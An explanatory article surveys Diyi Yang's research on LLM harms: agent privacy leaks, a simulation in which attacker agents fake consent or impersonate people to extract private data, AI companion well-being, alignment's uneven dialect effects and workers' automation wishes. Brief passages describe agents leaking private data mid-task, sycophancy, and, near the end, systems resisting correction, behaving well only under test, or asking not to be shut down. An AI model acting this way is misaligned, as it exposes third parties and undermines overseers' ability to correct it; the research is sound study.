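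*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), on which Yang was the last author, built 493 such cases from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from the public. The study relies on contextual integrity, the theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on what it is, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and how it is shared. Several of these factors are also among Hovy and Yang's social factors.

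The researchers first asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. They then put the model in the same situation as an agent, with the emails or calendar entries already open, and had it write the final message. GPT-4 did well on the questions but leaked private information in 25.68 percent of the messages, even when told to protect privacy. Llama-3-70B leaked in 38.69 percent.

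This is some of the best support for Yang's complaint that standalone questions are a poor test of social awareness. GPT-4 could often identify the privacy norm when asked but still broke it while doing a task. Shao and colleagues deliberately wrote vague requests and put sensitive material where the agent would come across it, so the percentages don't measure how often agents leak information in everyday use.

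Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, added an attacker, an agent that used conversation to try to get a third party's private information from a defender agent. A separate LLM studied the results and rewrote the attacker's instructions, then the defender's, and repeated the process. The researchers scored leaks from 0, when the defender revealed nothing, to 100 percent, when it revealed everything in its first action.

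In five scenarios chosen because little leaked at first, the average leak score began at 3.4 percent. It rose to 76.0 percent when the attacker learned to fake consent, and fell to 2.5 percent when the defender began checking for consent. Impersonation raised it to 42.2 percent, and stricter identity checks reduced it to 7.1 percent. The final defense also worked well in 100 other scenarios, but some weaker models gained little from it, perhaps because they couldn't follow its detailed instructions.

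A more capable defender model helped considerably. Upgrading the defender from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 cut the average score in the 100 scenarios from 31.2 to 16.5 percent under basic instructions, while the same upgrade for the attacker raised it only to 33.0 percent. But the impersonation attack still worked in three of five trials when Zhang and Yang tried it on GPT-5.1 in a real browser with a live email account.

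Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the underlying weakness persists. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

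## Slow harms, work, and whose idea of safety counts

Jailbreaks and hostile pop-ups do their damage in one conversation or one click, but much of Yang's other work concerns harm that takes months to appear, or that falls on some groups and not others. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bring this work together in a long survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Like Yang in her 2023 interview, they argue that people's needs and values belong in every stage of development, not just in a late round of training.

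The survey, which has more than 50 authors, appeared in May 2026 and grew out of a course Yang taught in fall 2024. Yang designed the outline and supervised the project, students wrote the first draft, and Caleb Ziems and Dora Zhao largely rewrote it. That July, Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey's main complaint for an industry audience in *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, with Yang again the last author. They wrote that developers still rely on technical scores that show little about whether a model benefits its users.

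One practical reason to start early is that the methods for making a model less toxic affect one another. Developers can filter toxic text out of the training data, train the model later to avoid toxic language, or screen its answers after release. Ziems and colleagues cite studies suggesting that toxic behavior is easier to train out of a model that has seen toxic text, so filtering the data may make the later training harder.

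Ziems and colleagues argue that the usual definition of safety, preventing harmful outputs, leaves out slow harms, disagreement over what counts as harm, and the good a model could do.

### Harms that build up

Most safety tests evaluate one answer at a time, but some behavior does harm only when repeated. The survey's main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister every week for a year and the chatbot always takes her side, she may stop calling her sister, even though each reply would have passed a safety test.

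Such harms are hard to study because experiments take a long time and may expose participants to the harm being studied, as Ziems and colleagues acknowledge. They raise the possibility of simulating users instead. That would avoid the ethical problem, but a useful simulation would need to capture how people change over months, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Yang's group surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Yutong Zhang led the study (Yanzhe Zhang led the one on pop-ups), and Yang was the last author. Of the participants, 237 also shared chat logs, which contained 464,687 messages.

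Only 11.8 percent of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51.0 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9 percent of those who shared chat logs had at least one companionship conversation. A company that only asked customers what they used its product for would miss most of this companionship use.

The researchers measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. In the survey data, heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being, whether the researchers identified it from people's stated purpose, their descriptions or their logs. Among people who gave companionship as their main purpose, the link to lower well-being was stronger for those who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed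 more about themselves. Neither of these two patterns was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions instead.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it made up for what they lacked. The unhappiness may have come before the chatbot use, and the researchers acknowledge that a single survey can't rule this out.

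Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year on, even after accounting for how they had used them before. Early use predicted lower well-being only indirectly, through continued use, and the link was tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in initial intensity would end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being.

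Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots take up time that people would otherwise spend together, since heavier users spent less time with others in person. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so the data would also fit people who lost touch with friends, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. Of the original participants, 63 percent did not return, and intensive users were among those more likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but how much that helps depends on how accurate their model of who dropped out is.

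Averages may also hide large differences between people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, reports that the same systems intensified users' existing emotional states, with good, neutral or bad results. If that is right, a small average effect could result from serious harm to some users and real comfort for others.

The follow-up gives developers good reason to track well-being over months and to stop treating time spent with a chatbot as proof of success. Zhang and colleagues also propose companions that join conversations among partners, relatives or friends. The evidence is too weak to justify telling a particular lonely person that a chatbot is making things worse.

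### Whose judgment a model learns

People's views of what is safe vary with age, gender and ethnicity, and training builds some people's views into the model. Ziems and colleagues conclude that developers should decide openly whose judgment counts. When a company hires people to rate the model's outputs, it chooses whose judgment counts, even if it never considers the question.

The group's main evidence on this point comes from an older paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). It compares nine small open models at different points in alignment, the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. In this training, a model usually learns first from examples of good answers and then from rankings of better and worse ones.

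They tested the models on English dialects using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model had to work out the word from the conversation. Before alignment, the models got about 5 to 8 percent right, and accuracy differed by about one percentage point between dialects. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. In one model, the first step of alignment training raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English.

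A company that reported only the average improvement would hide that Americans gained about twice as much as Indians. "Harm" may still seem the wrong word, because speakers of all three dialects got a better model. The raw models were also so bad at the game that an existing gap could hardly have shown up.

To measure opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Alignment moved the models toward American answers relative to answers from China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not significantly relative to those from Germany or Australia. The shifts were modest. Llama 2 began 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion and ended 3.5 points closer to American opinion.

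Other side effects were good. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and got significantly worse in none. The developers of one model had meant to train it in English, but 13.1 percent of their examples were in other languages, which probably explains much of its improvement. All four chat models, however, got worse at answering questions in Bengali, which had 71 examples.

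One result supports the survey's argument about early stages. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls. The chat model trained with it did not pick up this ranking, and its own stayed close to that of the raw model it came from. On subjects that late training doesn't cover, the original data may matter more than anything developers do afterwards. The team did not train its own models, so it could not isolate the cause, and results from models of this size and age are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

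Asking more people what they consider safe does not settle what to do when they disagree. People within a community disagree too, and a vote can override the minorities that participation was meant to include. Ziems and colleagues accept this but still support participation, pointing to work in political philosophy on balancing collective decisions against individual interests. This is a fair reply to the charge that the problem is hopeless, but it gives developers little practical guidance. The survey is more concrete about the political obstacle, which is that most companies have no incentive to share control. One alternative it cites is Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages with the communities that speak them.

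### Adapting to users and keeping firm limits

A model that adapts closely to each user may drop a safeguard because the user wants it gone, while a rigid model may refuse reasonable requests. Ziems and colleagues say developers have to manage this tension, but they offer no rule for resolving it.

A nurse and a person in crisis might ask the same question about a dangerous dose. To tell them apart, a model has to give weight to the reasons and background they provide. But as the persuasion experiments showed, a false reason can look just like a true one.

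One option is to let users control things like tone and level of detail, but keep limits fixed where a mistake could badly hurt someone else. This would handle requests for help with fraud, but it would do less about slow harms, because the person harmed by a flattering chatbot may be the one who asked for flattery.

### Doing good as well as avoiding harm

A chatbot that refused every request would pass many safety tests but help nobody. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should also ask what would benefit people, which may not be a more agreeable model. They cite a 2024 proposal by Cai and colleagues for "antagonistic" AI that disagrees and interrupts, and compare it to a teacher who challenges a student. They also want more attention to groups, for example through models that help people with opposing views find common ground.

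But "benefit" is at least as vague as "harm". A company could cite benefits to justify overriding what users want or trading away safeguards for usefulness. Ziems and colleagues concede that people disagree about benefits just as they do about safety, and again propose involving the people affected.

Work is a good place to try this because researchers can ask people about tasks they know well. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Yijia Shao had also led the PrivacyLens study, and Yang was again the last author. Between January and May 2025, workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task completely for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The team also asked 52 AI experts to judge what agents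 could already do.

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. Since 3 meant "moderately", the enthusiasm was fairly mild, and only 7.1 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks scored above 3. One worker there wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation".

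The survey also asked how much people should stay involved, on a five-level scale from an agent that works alone to one that cannot function without constant human input. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted the middle level, an equal partnership. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts judged that agents could do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmer and travel agent.

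Shao and colleagues report a mismatch between these wishes and investment. They matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41.0 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. The 2026 survey repeats this finding as a warning that the industry may be favoring replacement over assistance. The evidence is weaker than the warning suggests, because the number of companies per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and tasks they did not. Investors therefore seem to have ignored workers' wishes more than gone against them.

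Workers' wishes are also an incomplete guide to their interests. Participants may have misjudged what agents can do, or held back in their answers because they feared surveillance or losing their jobs, and the task list leaves out work that AI may create. The experts' ratings describe the agents of early 2025 and are now out of date, but the tasks people want to keep doing themselves may change more slowly.

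### Skills, workload and access

Even tools that workers want can have effects they didn't choose. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin as evidence that people who use AI may finish a task sooner but learn less that is useful later. Handing over a whole task is more likely to erode skill than questioning and correcting a model's draft. Novices are especially at risk because they tend to rely on AI less critically and may overestimate their understanding.

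AI may also add to people's work. Experiments on single tasks generally find that AI saves time, but a job contains many tasks, along with colleagues and deadlines. The survey describes a study of a technology company with about 200 employees, in which AI use led people to take on more tasks and increased their mental load. Teachers often spend extra time checking what a model has produced. Each task can take less time while the number of tasks grows, so these findings are compatible with the experiments. Ziems and colleagues want employers to measure the quality of work as well as its speed, and to interview workers about effort that these measurements don't capture.

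They therefore advise matching the amount of human oversight to the task and to the skills of the person and the model, since checking everything an agent does can waste the time the agent was meant to save. This is sensible for drafting a report, but harder to apply when one wrong click can compromise the agent.

The benefits may also be unevenly spread. A 2024 study cited in the survey found that ChatGPT use was higher in American areas with more education, higher incomes and denser populations. Access has widened quickly since then, and ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to the survey. But the same subscription may still be less useful to people whose dialect the model handles less well. Ziems and colleagues recommend capable open models, training in how to use AI, and continued work on these performance gaps.

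### Therapy and other sensitive uses

Yang's strongest public criticism is of using LLMs where people are vulnerable. In Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren’t Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard*, an undated article that appears to be from 2023, she called the push into areas such as healthcare and psychotherapy troubling. She said that without further training and tests of their effect on people, LLMs were "very likely to either cause harm to many people or have no benefit".

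The article explains why expert approval isn't enough. The psychologist David Yeager and his colleagues had an LLM write a speech to calm students on their first day of middle-school math. It sounded like something a teacher would say, but it did not reduce their anxiety. After further training on speeches by expert teachers, the model wrote speeches about 80 percent as effective as the experts' own. Only a test on students could have revealed the difference. Yang called for shared data sets and standard tests so that researchers could do such work at scale.

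She is open to some uses of LLMs in mental health. In a November 2024 Stanford University interview, *Diyi Yang on language, computers, and societal impact*, she described CARE, a system in which novice counselors practice on simulated patients and get advice from an AI mentor. Any mistake the system makes reaches a trainee before it can reach a patient.

People already bring serious problems to chatbots that were not designed for therapy. In the 2025 companion study, 18.0 percent of conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that such products make clear that the chatbot is not a person and cannot replace human care. They also recommend that developers test ways to detect distress and direct users to qualified help.

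### Loss of control

Most of the risks Yang teaches are of this kind. In *Risk and Safety in LLMs*, an undated set of slides for her Stanford course, she uses a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues with six families of risk: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like interaction, and environmental and economic damage. Humans losing control of AI is not one of the six. A limited search found no public statement by Yang on AI takeover, regulation or pausing AI development.

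People who put loss of control first, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, think AI systems could become much more capable than people, and they point out that nobody knows how to guarantee what goals such a system would have. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. It might also behave well in tests until it no longer needed to. People can study and fix a harmful companion chatbot, but they may not get a second chance with a system they can't stop. On this view, even a fairly small probability of losing control justifies putting that risk first.

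This argument also challenges the survey's priorities. Deciding whose values a model should follow achieves little if developers can't make it follow any values reliably. Someone who puts present harms first can answer that those harms can already be measured, while the case for worrying about takeover depends on predictions about systems that don't yet exist.

The two concerns overlap in places. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that training on human feedback made models more likely to echo users' opinions and to generate requests not to be shut down. Such requests are weak evidence of what a model would do, but the finding suggests that one training method can contribute to both problems. Deskilling also matters to both sides, because people who can no longer do a job themselves will find it harder to notice when an AI system is doing it wrong.
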